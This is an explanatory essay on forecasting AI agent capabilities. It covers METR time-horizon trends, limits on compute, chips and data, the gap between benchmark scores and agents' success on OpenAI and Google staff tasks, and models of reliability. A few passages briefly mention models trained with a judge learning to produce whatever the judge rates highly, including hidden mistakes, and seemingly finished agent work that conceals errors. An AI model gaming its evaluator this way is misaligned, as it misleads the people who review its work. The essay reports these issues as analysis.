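Redwood Research tested whether higher spending per task explains the growth by recalculating the time-horizon trend with limits on cost. The doubling time remained around three months even under the strictest limits. Models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make them look more affordable than they are. Still, the result is good evidence that higher spending does not explain most of the growth.

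The supply of chips for running models is growing more slowly than demand. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while the amount of text that AI systems process appears to grow about tenfold. When Epoch AI accounted for memory and communication between chips, it found that capacity for agents had recently grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw compute. Even so, a shortage forces developers to choose between serving customers and training the next model.

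### Data as an explanation for longer time horizons

The step model may explain why compute and task length have grown together. An AI system fails a step when it has not learned how to do it, and training on more data leaves fewer unfamiliar steps. If the failure rate falls as a power of the amount of relevant data, and developers increase that data exponentially, task length grows exponentially. On this account, compute matters largely because developers can use it to process more data or generate new data.

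If progress comes from more training data, it should be uneven. Millions of programming exercises would do little for a model's ability to negotiate or run a laboratory, where it has had less practice. METR's finding that time horizons differ by orders of magnitude between fields fits this prediction. The data account explains less well why reasoning models do better when they think for longer, without any new training. It is also hard to test, because a page from the internet and an attempt at a programming task are not comparable units of data.

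### Whether the acceleration since 2024 is temporary

Forecasts that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 are based on the limited room to scale up reinforcement learning. It used only a small share of training compute when reasoning models first appeared, so developers could expand it much faster than their total compute, but only until it became a large share.

For example, suppose total training compute grows fivefold a year, while the compute used for reinforcement learning starts at 1% of the total and grows 25-fold a year. Reinforcement learning's share rises to 5% after one year and 25% after two. It would exceed 100% before the end of the third year, so the faster growth has to end by then. If the share starts at 10%, the faster growth has to end within 18 months.

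The gains from such a surge remain after it ends, and growth continues from the higher level. If task length doubles every three and a half months instead of every seven, after two years it will be about ten times longer than it would have been on the old trend.

The catch-up argument can explain why task length began to grow faster while compute grew at a steady rate. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, although data on the newest models are limited. Over that period, METR's doubling time for task length fell from about seven months to 131 days or less. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, steady growth in compute should have produced steady growth in task length. A new method that makes better use of compute could account for the faster growth, which would be temporary if it came from catching up.

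Results from later in 2026 do not show the expected slowdown. The first reasoning model in Epoch AI's series, o1-mini, scored 137 on the ECI in September 2024. Growth of 14 points a year from there would have put the top score at about 165 in September 2026, and Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 166 that month. If growth had fallen back at the start of 2026 to the 6 points a year of non-reasoning models, the top score would have been about 159. On 5 November, Epoch AI still put the growth rate at 14 points a year.

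These results count against a slowdown early in 2026, but the forecasts also allowed for one in 2027. Reinforcement learning may not yet have reached its limit, or other improvements may have replaced some of its contribution. GPT-6 Astra's strong results without written reasoning suggest that the underlying models have also improved, which supports the second explanation. AI tools that help researchers may also have contributed.

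### Limits on spending, chips and electricity

The length of training runs may be the first driver to reach its limit. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier models to reach that length around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. Without longer runs, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips or spreading a run across several data centres.

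Leading developers can also increase their compute for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's supply triples, a 20% share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five. Their share would stop growing sooner if other leading developers expanded just as quickly. After that, leading developers' compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

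If chips improve 1.5-fold a year, sustaining fourfold growth beyond that point would require spending to rise about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, annual investment would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of the world's present economic output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. It does not expect progress to stop, because the stock of chips can keep growing for years even if annual spending stays flat.

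Epoch AI concluded in an August 2026 case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the first constraint on growth in frontier compute. Chips, however, were already scarce. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and its customers were asking for more. The price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% by May.

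Earlier growth benefited from existing manufacturing capacity. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT appeared. Manufacturers could adapt those designs for AI and shift production from other chips, but they can make that shift only once. Further growth requires new factories.

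New data centres also take time to build. Epoch AI estimates about two years for a one-gigawatt site, which draws about as much power as a million American homes. Investors must therefore commit money long before they know how well the next generation of models will sell. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Edelman and Ho (2025) expect that compute will grow more slowly as the wait between investment and use gets longer.

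OpenAI's data-centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, and Epoch AI considers 12 gigawatts a plausible reading of the company's plans for 2027. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a construction cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, so the additional capacity would cost about $380 billion. If capacity kept growing at the 2025 to 2027 rate for two more years, OpenAI would reach 75 gigawatts, as much power as 75 million American homes use.

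None of these constraints had stopped the construction boom by late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024, examined power, chip manufacturing, data and communication delays between chips, and concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the largest run known to Epoch AI, which trained xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year, they would reach that size around 2029.

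### Limits on data and practice tasks

Developers may run out of good human-written text before then. Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch AI estimate that this supply is about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and that training would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that the shortage of text will combine with slower growth in compute after 2028.

Reinforcement learning has already reduced the dependence on human text, because a computer can generate practice problems and use a model's successful attempts for further training. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that data from a model's own interactions, in simulations and in the real world, may allow developers to overcome the shortage of human text relatively smoothly. Reinforcement learning is the clearest case of a new method pushing back a limit on progress, but it works best where software can judge the result.

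The cost of practice tasks is harder to forecast because it varies widely between fields. Longer tasks provide feedback less often. An agent that needs a minute per attempt can receive 1,440 scores a day, while one that needs eight hours receives three. Running many copies at once produces more scores but uses more compute. In fields such as medicine or management, developers may also need experts to judge the work, or may have to wait months to learn whether a decision was good.

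### What slower growth in compute would do

If limits on compute slow progress, Kwa and colleagues expect more investment in algorithms to offset part of the slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues expect a larger slowdown, because in their model slower growth in compute also slows the discovery of better algorithms. They combined the model with OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would then complete month-long tasks with 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and the delay at 80% success would be seven years.

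The faster growth since 2024 makes the delay to month-long tasks less likely. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, models would complete month-long tasks with 50% success in mid-2027, before the expected slowdown. They would reach 80% success on those tasks about 9 to 15 months later, depending on how large the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons remains.

A slowdown would still affect longer tasks. The next table applies the proportional model to the step from one-month tasks to one-year tasks, which takes 3.6 doublings. The rate in the last row is roughly what better chips alone would eventually provide if spending stayed flat.

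| Annual growth in compute | Doubling time of task length | Time from month-long to year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 131 days | 15 months |
| 2.5-fold | 230 days | 27 months |
| 1.5-fold | 520 days | 5 years |

Task length grows exponentially in every row, but the slowest rate adds almost four years to the wait. A new method that made better use of compute would shorten the wait, as reinforcement learning appears to have done after 2024.

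## Whether test gains carry over to real work

Forecasts that extend METR's time horizons to jobs usually assume that models improve about as fast at ordinary work as at test tasks. In late 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released figures on how often AI agents succeed at tasks from the companies' own staff. The tasks that agents complete reliably at these companies are much shorter than METR's tests would suggest. It is harder to tell whether agents are also improving more slowly at this work.

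### How test tasks differ from ordinary work

Automatic scoring restricts the form a solution can take. METR's researchers, quoted by Witkin, say this makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for "sensible value judgments". For example, a program can check whether code returns the right number, but not whether colleagues will be able to maintain it or whether anyone needed it.

Test tasks also come with clear goals. Lee points out that in real workplaces people are often unsure what needs doing, goals change during a project, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the result is good. Whoever writes a benchmark task has already done this part of the work by choosing the problem, collecting the files and deciding what counts as a solution.

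A test task must supply nearly all the information needed to solve it, but employees rely on unwritten knowledge, such as which of two datasets is out of date or why the team rejected the obvious repair last year. This knowledge probably explains much of the difference between METR's maintainers and its contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long to make the same repairs. Agents fail more often without it, and they compete with people who work faster because they have it.

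METR expects that its tasks would be harder if agents had to coordinate or compete with others. Few of the tasks penalise mistakes, so an agent can usually try again after a failed attempt. Suppose a task has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. It completes the task 60% of the time if every mistake is final, and 98% of the time if it notices each mistake and can redo the step once. At work, an agent that deletes a database or wastes a week of computing time may not get a second attempt.

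These differences make real work harder than the tests, but they don't necessarily make progress slower. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on METR's messier tasks but still improved on them at a similar rate. It's unclear whether the same holds for work much messier than any of METR's tasks.

### Why training favours checkable tasks

Progress on such work may be slower because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, which is easy to provide only when software can do the scoring. Newsroom America reports that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. Developers can also ask people or another model to judge the attempts, but training then rewards whatever the judge rates highly, including work with mistakes that the judge missed.

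The gains of 2025 fit this explanation. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl found striking improvements where answers are easy to verify. Between the start of 2025 and October, the best score rose from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions, and from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics test. Most of these gains came without larger training runs. Bengio and his co-authors also warned that developers sometimes tune models to benchmarks in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real applications.

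Benchmark designers need tasks that software can score, and so do developers who train models. Benchmarks therefore tend to cover the skills that current training improves fastest, so the average gain on benchmarks probably overstates the average gain across all work, even if every benchmark is accurate. Epoch AI similarly cautions that the acceleration it measured after 2024 may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify.

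Uneven progress matters most for jobs that combine both kinds of skill. Suppose a project succeeds only if an agent chooses a sensible approach and implements it correctly. At first the agent chooses well 30% of the time and implements well 50% of the time, so it completes 15% of projects. A year later it chooses well 40% of the time and implements well 95% of the time, so it completes 38%. Its success rate has more than doubled, mostly because of better implementation. Further training in implementation could add only two more percentage points.

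### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on agents' performance at work. Its first report, *Research acceleration* (2026), appeared on 6 September and covered January to July. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify tasks that its research staff had given to coding agents, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, and left out chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. The report counted everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

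Success rates generally rose over those seven months, but a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. The same report announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with frequent intervention, because the intern works under human direction and OpenAI's definition doesn't require a particular success rate.

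OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up published on 18 November, gave success rates for agents working on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates varied widely between kinds of work. The next table combines OpenAI's figures with two from a Russian account of the report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

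| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Programming and related engineering have the lowest rates, even though benchmark gains have been largest there. So being able to check a field's work in principle is not enough for test gains to carry over to real work. Code that serves a model to customers, for example, has to work with a large existing system, and a short test may not reveal that it fails under heavy load.

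Some failures are also hard to notice. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. OpenAI's staff also found the agents weak at planning experiments and judging research.

Agents that fail at half of their longer assignments can still be valuable to people who check the results. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The choice was hypothetical and the respondents build the product, so the poll is weak evidence about productivity, but it suggests that agents are more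 useful than their unaided success rates indicate.

### Naam's estimate of the gap

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared these figures with the benchmarks. He calculated that the length of task agents complete with 80% success is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an upward adjustment. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. The chart resembles OpenAI's but covers a single period, so it gives no growth rate.

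Naam calculated the benchmark estimates by converting ECI scores into 80% horizons at the usual five points per doubling. This gave roughly six hours for Google, 41 times its internal figure, and nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its internal figure. Naam argues that charts based on METR's tests are therefore badly misleading about what AI can do in practice. METR had already warned that an expert might need only a tenth of the time its testers took, but these gaps are larger than tenfold.

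Part of the gap depends on the conversion from ECI to hours, which goes beyond the range METR has measured well. According to Naam, the 80% horizon on METR's chart had reached four hours with Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes and 27 times Google's nine minutes. The models OpenAI used in October were newer and probably had horizons longer than four hours, so these ratios are more likely to be too low than too high.

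The choice of whose time to measure could account for much of the remaining gap. METR timed skilled programmers who were new to the code. OpenAI's reports describe task length as the time a human would need, without specifying how well that person knows the company's systems. If the estimates reflect the pace of OpenAI's own researchers, dividing 33 by METR's factor of 5 to 18 leaves a gap of roughly two- to sevenfold, but if they reflect a newcomer's pace, the whole gap remains. Human times are uncertain even within METR's data. ErnestScribbler found that an error as large as the usual difference between testers would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

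Naam raised OpenAI's figure because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and because the agents' tools sometimes fail. Such problems proportionally lower an 80% horizon much more than a 50% horizon. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 133 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on tasks that it could in principle complete. If one task in ten is impossible, the agent needs 89% success on the others to reach 80% overall. On the same success curve, its measured 80% horizon falls to about 6 minutes, and its 50% horizon falls to 95 minutes. If more than one task in five were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

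The adjustment makes the comparison with benchmarks fairer, because benchmark designers try to remove broken tasks. But it may also remove some of the difficulty of real work. A good employee asks what an ambiguous request means, and an agent that instead acts on the wrong interpretation has failed at something employers care about. Naam reports that the adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much.

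The sample is also selective, because researchers decide what to delegate. They may keep for themselves the tasks they expect agents to fail, which would raise the measured success rate. OpenAI's requirement that tasks have a clear outcome probably raises it too, by leaving out the most open-ended work. On the other hand, researchers have little reason to delegate a ten-minute job that takes five minutes to explain, so the short tasks in the data may be unusually awkward. Nobody has published the success rate on a random sample of all the work in an AI company.

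### A constant gap or slower growth

How a gap between tests and work affects forecasts depends heavily on how fast the horizon at work grows. Suppose the horizon on tests is eight hours and doubles every four months, while the horizon at work is 15 minutes, a 32-fold gap. The table compares a work horizon that also doubles every four months with one that doubles every eight months.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
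|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 8 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours | 4,096 hours |
| Work, same growth rate | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 16 hours | 128 hours |
| Work, half the growth rate | 15 minutes | 42 minutes | 2 hours | 5.7 hours |

If ability grows at the same rate at work as on tests, the gap stays at 32-fold and agents reach every task length at work 20 months later than on tests. Extrapolating from the tests then gives the right growth rate but dates that are too early. If ability grows more slowly at work, the delay keeps lengthening, from 40 months for eight-hour tasks to 52 months for 64-hour tasks. In that case, the test trend also overstates how fast useful ability grows.

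Naam argues that the gap is widening. He acknowledges that steady doubling would soon close even a hundredfold gap, since that takes only about seven doublings. But he finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than predicted by METR's trend or the original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of rapid AI progress.

The published success rates allow a rough check. The typical task length is assumed to be the geometric mean of each range's limits, which is 170 minutes for two-to-four-hour tasks and 339 minutes for four-to-eight-hour tasks. METR's logistic formula is then fitted to the two rates in each month. In March, the odds of success were 0.30 on the shorter tasks and 0.15 on the longer ones. The odds halved as task length doubled, so β was 1. In October, the odds were 0.85 and 0.54, which gives a flatter curve with β = 0.66.

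| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months. METR's original trend would have given twofold growth over the same seven months, and the faster trend for models since 2023 would have given threefold. At this threshold, the horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI therefore grew about as fast as METR measured on its tests.

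The comparison is less favourable against OpenAI's own benchmark results. TechRadar reports that the company's internal capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per doubling, that is 3.8-fold growth in seven months. Measured against the index, the gap widened about 1.4-fold at 50% success and almost threefold at 80%.

The 80% figures are much less reliable than the 50% figures, because they extend the curve from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would hardly change. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly a coincidence, since he allowed for impossible tasks and this calculation doesn't. Naam also used more of OpenAI's data, including its monthly series, so his finding of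 slow growth at 80% is better evidence than the two data points used here.

Changes in what researchers delegate could have distorted both growth rates. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better choices about which tasks to hand over could explain some of the improvement. If so, the agents themselves improved less than their success rates did.

Success rates in real work can also understate progress, because users may give better agents harder tasks. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, users of its coding agent Codex moved to longer and more difficult tasks as the agent improved, and by May 2026 more than 70% had asked for something that would take a person over an hour. Tasks of the same length may also have become harder. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of routine tasks and 20% of novel ones. If 80% of their tasks are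 routine, their overall success rate is 60%. If the agents improve to 80% and 30%, but only 40% of the tasks users give them are now routine, the overall rate falls to 50%.

Slow growth at high reliability may be temporary. On METR's tests, the 80% horizon also lagged behind the 50% horizon during 2025. It then rose within months from 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, although METR enlarged its task collection in between.

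The data show a large gap in level at 80% success, though its exact size depends on who is timed. They also give some evidence of slower growth at that threshold, from a few months at one company. Agents' success on tasks of several hours at least doubled between March and October, so the data do not show that useful ability has stopped growing exponentially. Someone who needs agents that work unsupervised therefore has little reason to trust dates extrapolated from METR's chart. The evidence against using the chart's growth rate is much weaker for work in which people check the results and discard the failures.

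### Work that depends on judgment

OpenAI's success rates cover only tasks whose outcome the company could establish. To examine tasks without such an outcome, Kinniment and colleagues included some in their November update that depend on judgment and bear on whether AI could automate AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

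These results are about how capable models are, and there is less evidence about how quickly they improve. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. A design could presumably meet the bar without being good enough for METR to use. Models have clearly improved at this task, but the ratings only rank them, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time or to determine whether the improvement was faster or slower than on programming tasks.

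Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said a fuller understanding would need much more work.

METR has also tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anyone can measure the result, but the steps can't be specified in advance. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared the cost of improvements made by people and by agents. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value below it, and people are better value above it.

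METR estimated that a person needs about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, to make training 1% faster. Most of that time goes on ideas that fail. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 to improve on a training-speed record from March 2026. At the estimated rate, people would make training about 4% faster for that amount. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. Of the later models, GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

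The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be used, but found many of them unoriginal. Agents did well on cheap, simple improvements and fell behind people as the budget grew. As with METR's evaluation designs, newer models did better than older ones but were still worse than people at the harder part of the work. The human cost estimate is very uncertain, and the test started from a version that volunteers had already improved many times, which makes further gains hard to find.

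Trends on hard-to-verify tasks will be slow to emerge because an expert has to read each evaluation design, experts may disagree, and it can take months to find out whether a research idea is good. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the November update, expects these trends to remain difficult to establish.

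## Why a weak system can still improve quickly

In late 2026, AI agents working alone inside leading AI companies reliably complete only short tasks. People often infer from such faults that much more capable systems must be a long way off. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Present AI systems are unreliable, and they are uneven, doing well at some hard tasks and badly at easier ones.
2. Systems with such faults are far from mature.
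3. Therefore large gains in what AI can do are far off.

The fact that a system is far from mature doesn't imply that its maturity is far off, because the first "far" refers to how much the system has to improve and the second to how long that will take. A large improvement takes a long time only if progress is slow, so the argument also needs a premise about the rate of progress.

### Marcus's critique

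Gary Marcus published a critique of METR's chart in May 2026, after METR added Claude Mythos Preview to it. He argues that a 50% success rate is not reliability and that skill at software tasks is not general intelligence. A model that completes 16-hour programming tasks may not be able to do other things that people do in 16 hours, such as watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. Even within software, an engineer may oversee projects that last months or years.

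Marcus also suspects that much of the recent progress came from tools such as code interpreters and verification programs rather than from larger models. These tools work best in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answer. He guessed that Claude Mythos Preview would score under 20% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of how many online jobs an AI system can do, and that few human jobs could therefore be fully replaced yet.

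These claims are about the level of AI in May 2026, and Marcus concludes from them only that nobody needs to panic yet. He argues separately against expecting rapid future progress, which he says commits the "trillion pound baby" fallacy. A baby may double its weight in its first four months, but it won't keep growing at that rate, which would bring it to a trillion pounds by age 12. He expects AI progress to slow because energy or chips run short, because training aimed at benchmarks has limits, or because present methods cannot solve some kinds of problem.

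A baby's growth shows why long extrapolations are risky and why immaturity is a poor guide to speed. Newborns are helpless, yet they gain weight faster in percentage terms than they ever will again. A 7.5-pound baby must double its weight 4.3 times to reach 150 pounds. If each doubling took four months, this would take 17 months. In reality, the second doubling takes about two years and the later ones take most of childhood. We know this from watching other children grow up, and could not have worked it out from how weak a newborn is.

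### How long a shortfall lasts

Suppose a system has to improve by a factor of k to be good enough for some purpose. If the quantity that matters doubles every T months, the wait is

wait = T · log₂(k)

Naam estimates a 33-fold gap between benchmarks and work at OpenAI at 80% success, which suggests a realistic value for k. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings (2^5 = 32). The table shows how long agents would need to close it under different assumptions about growth.

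| Growth in task length | Time to grow 33-fold |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 18 months |
| Doubles every 7 months | 35 months |
| Doubles every 19 months | 8 years |
| Doubles in 3.6 months, then each doubling takes 50% longer than the last | 4 years |
| Doubles in 3.6 months, then gains the same number of minutes every 3.6 months | 10 years |
| Levels off at 20 times the present length | never |

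OpenAI's published success rates imply a doubling time of roughly 19 months for the 80% horizon between March and October 2026. That estimate uses very little data, but it shows that progress this slow is plausible. The same shortfall could last a year and a half or most of a decade, depending on the doubling time.

An error in the size of the shortfall matters less than an error in the growth rate. If the true shortfall were 66-fold instead of 33-fold, the wait at 3.6 months per doubling would rise from 18 months to 22. If the shortfall were 33-fold but each doubling took twice as long as expected, the wait would rise to 36 months. A critic who shows that agents are only half as good as their developers believe delays the forecast by one doubling time. To delay it by many years, the critic has to show that growth is slow or about to slow, for example because developers will run out of chips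 or practice tasks.

### Small gains in accuracy and long tasks

One reason that weak systems can improve quickly is that long tasks magnify small changes in accuracy. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a general formula for the step model, in which steps are independent and one mistake ruins the task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing the task falls to s when the number of steps reaches

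H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Success on a 200-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | almost 0% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 98% |

On a test of single steps, an agent that gets 99% right would look almost the same as one that gets 99.9% right. On a 200-step task where every step must be right, the first agent usually fails and the second usually succeeds. Someone who tried the weaker agent on such tasks would reasonably call it useless, but could be wrong to expect a long wait for a useful one.

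Each doubling of task length still requires the model to halve its error rate, and the formula does not show that developers can keep halving it.

Real models do not fit the assumptions exactly. Sinha and his co-authors gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. In every turn they named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns.

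Accuracy per step also declined as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers inserted mistakes into the record of a model's earlier answers. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models did not.

Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps that models could complete in a single turn. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, could not complete four steps. R1, the reasoning version of the same model, completed more than 100, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Going from 4 steps to 100 takes 4.6 doublings, close to the five needed to make up a 33-fold shortfall. The task was artificial, so the gain does not carry over directly to real work, but it shows how much a single change in method can improve a system that fails within a few steps.

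### Reliability above 50%

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* applies the same idea to METR's results, measuring task length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute, doubling the length of a task squares the agent's chance of success. An agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time.

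This model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. Each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, cuts the horizon to a tenth. Recovering that factor of ten takes 3.3 doublings, which is nearly two years if the horizon doubles every seven months and one year if it doubles every 3.6 months.

Claude Opus 4.5 does not fit the prediction. Its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but The Decoder reported that METR measured 27 minutes. The model was therefore much less reliable on short tasks than its 50% horizon suggested, as one would expect if Marcus's objection is right.

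Ord gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task. A shape parameter of 1 means a constant rate, and a lower value means the rate falls. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 for AI models. At 0.6, the 80% horizon is 15% of the 50% horizon, so Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would be 44 minutes. This is closer to the measured value but still too high. The remaining gap puzzled Ord, who thought noise might explain it.

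Hamilton's value for METR's human testers was lower still, at 0.37. With that shape, the human 80% horizon would be about 5% of the 50% horizon, so a wide gap between the two thresholds also appears in human results. But part of the human gap may come from combining testers of different ability, so the gap doesn't show that any one person is this inconsistent.

Mixing easy and hard tasks can produce the same effect. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the other half, with a constant failure rate on each task. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is 111 minutes and its 80% horizon is 21 minutes, about a fifth of the 50% horizon instead of a third. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that it is impossible to tell from a curve as flat as Claude Opus 4.5's whether the cause is such a mixture or a failure rate that falls during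 each task.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the failure rate changes during the task. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice at one task is as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long. Zhao tested METR's data against this prediction and found no evidence that the failure rate falls during a task. For the five best models in METR's original data, it appeared to rise, as it did in Sinha and colleagues' adding task. The result for version 1.1 depends on whether METR timed the tasks or estimated their lengths, and the method requires assumptions that nobody can check with these data.

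Forecasts of an agent's progress depend on why it fails. An agent that makes random slips on every task can improve by checking its work or trying again, but one that always fails at certain tasks lacks some skill and will keep failing until its developers supply it. METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third, which suggests that missing skills account for many of the failures.

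Nobody knows how long the 99% horizon is. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve puts it at one-twentieth of the length METR's curve gives, although the two curves fit the data about equally well. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, which would take 16 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or 30 months if it doubles every seven. Marcus is therefore right that the lack of data at high reliability is a serious gap. The missing data makes the size of the shortfall very uncertain, but it is not evidence that reliability improves slowly.

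Some evidence suggests that reliability improves quickly. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled as fast as the 50% horizon up to early 2025. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in February 2026 that the 80% horizon on cybersecurity tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, its estimate had been eight months. Hamilton's analysis also supports this, because the shape of the curve hardly changed from one model to the next while the failure rate fell at every task length. If this continues, the 99% horizon will grow as fast as the others, from a much lower starting point.

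### Bottlenecks, tools and new methods

When a task requires many steps, an agent can improve steadily while its completion rate stays at zero. AISI's test "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22, which is 38% more, and AISI reported in April 2026 that it was the first model to finish the test, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished in 6 of 10.

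A system that completes none of its tasks may be one improvement away from success, or a hundred. Partial scores, such as the number of steps completed, are more informative, but they can also mislead if the last steps are the hardest.

Better tools can let an agent complete longer tasks without any change to the model. An agent that makes a mistake in 5% of its steps has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 14 steps. Suppose its developers add a program that catches nine out of ten mistakes in time for the agent to correct them. The effective error rate falls to 0.5%, and the agent has the same chance of completing a task of about 138 steps.

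Marcus may be right that tools of this kind produced much of the recent progress. Whether an improvement came from the model or from the software around it makes no difference to a user who wants a job done, but it does affect which tasks improve and how long the improvement can continue. A code checker doesn't help with a business plan, and once it catches nearly every mistake, a better checker adds little.

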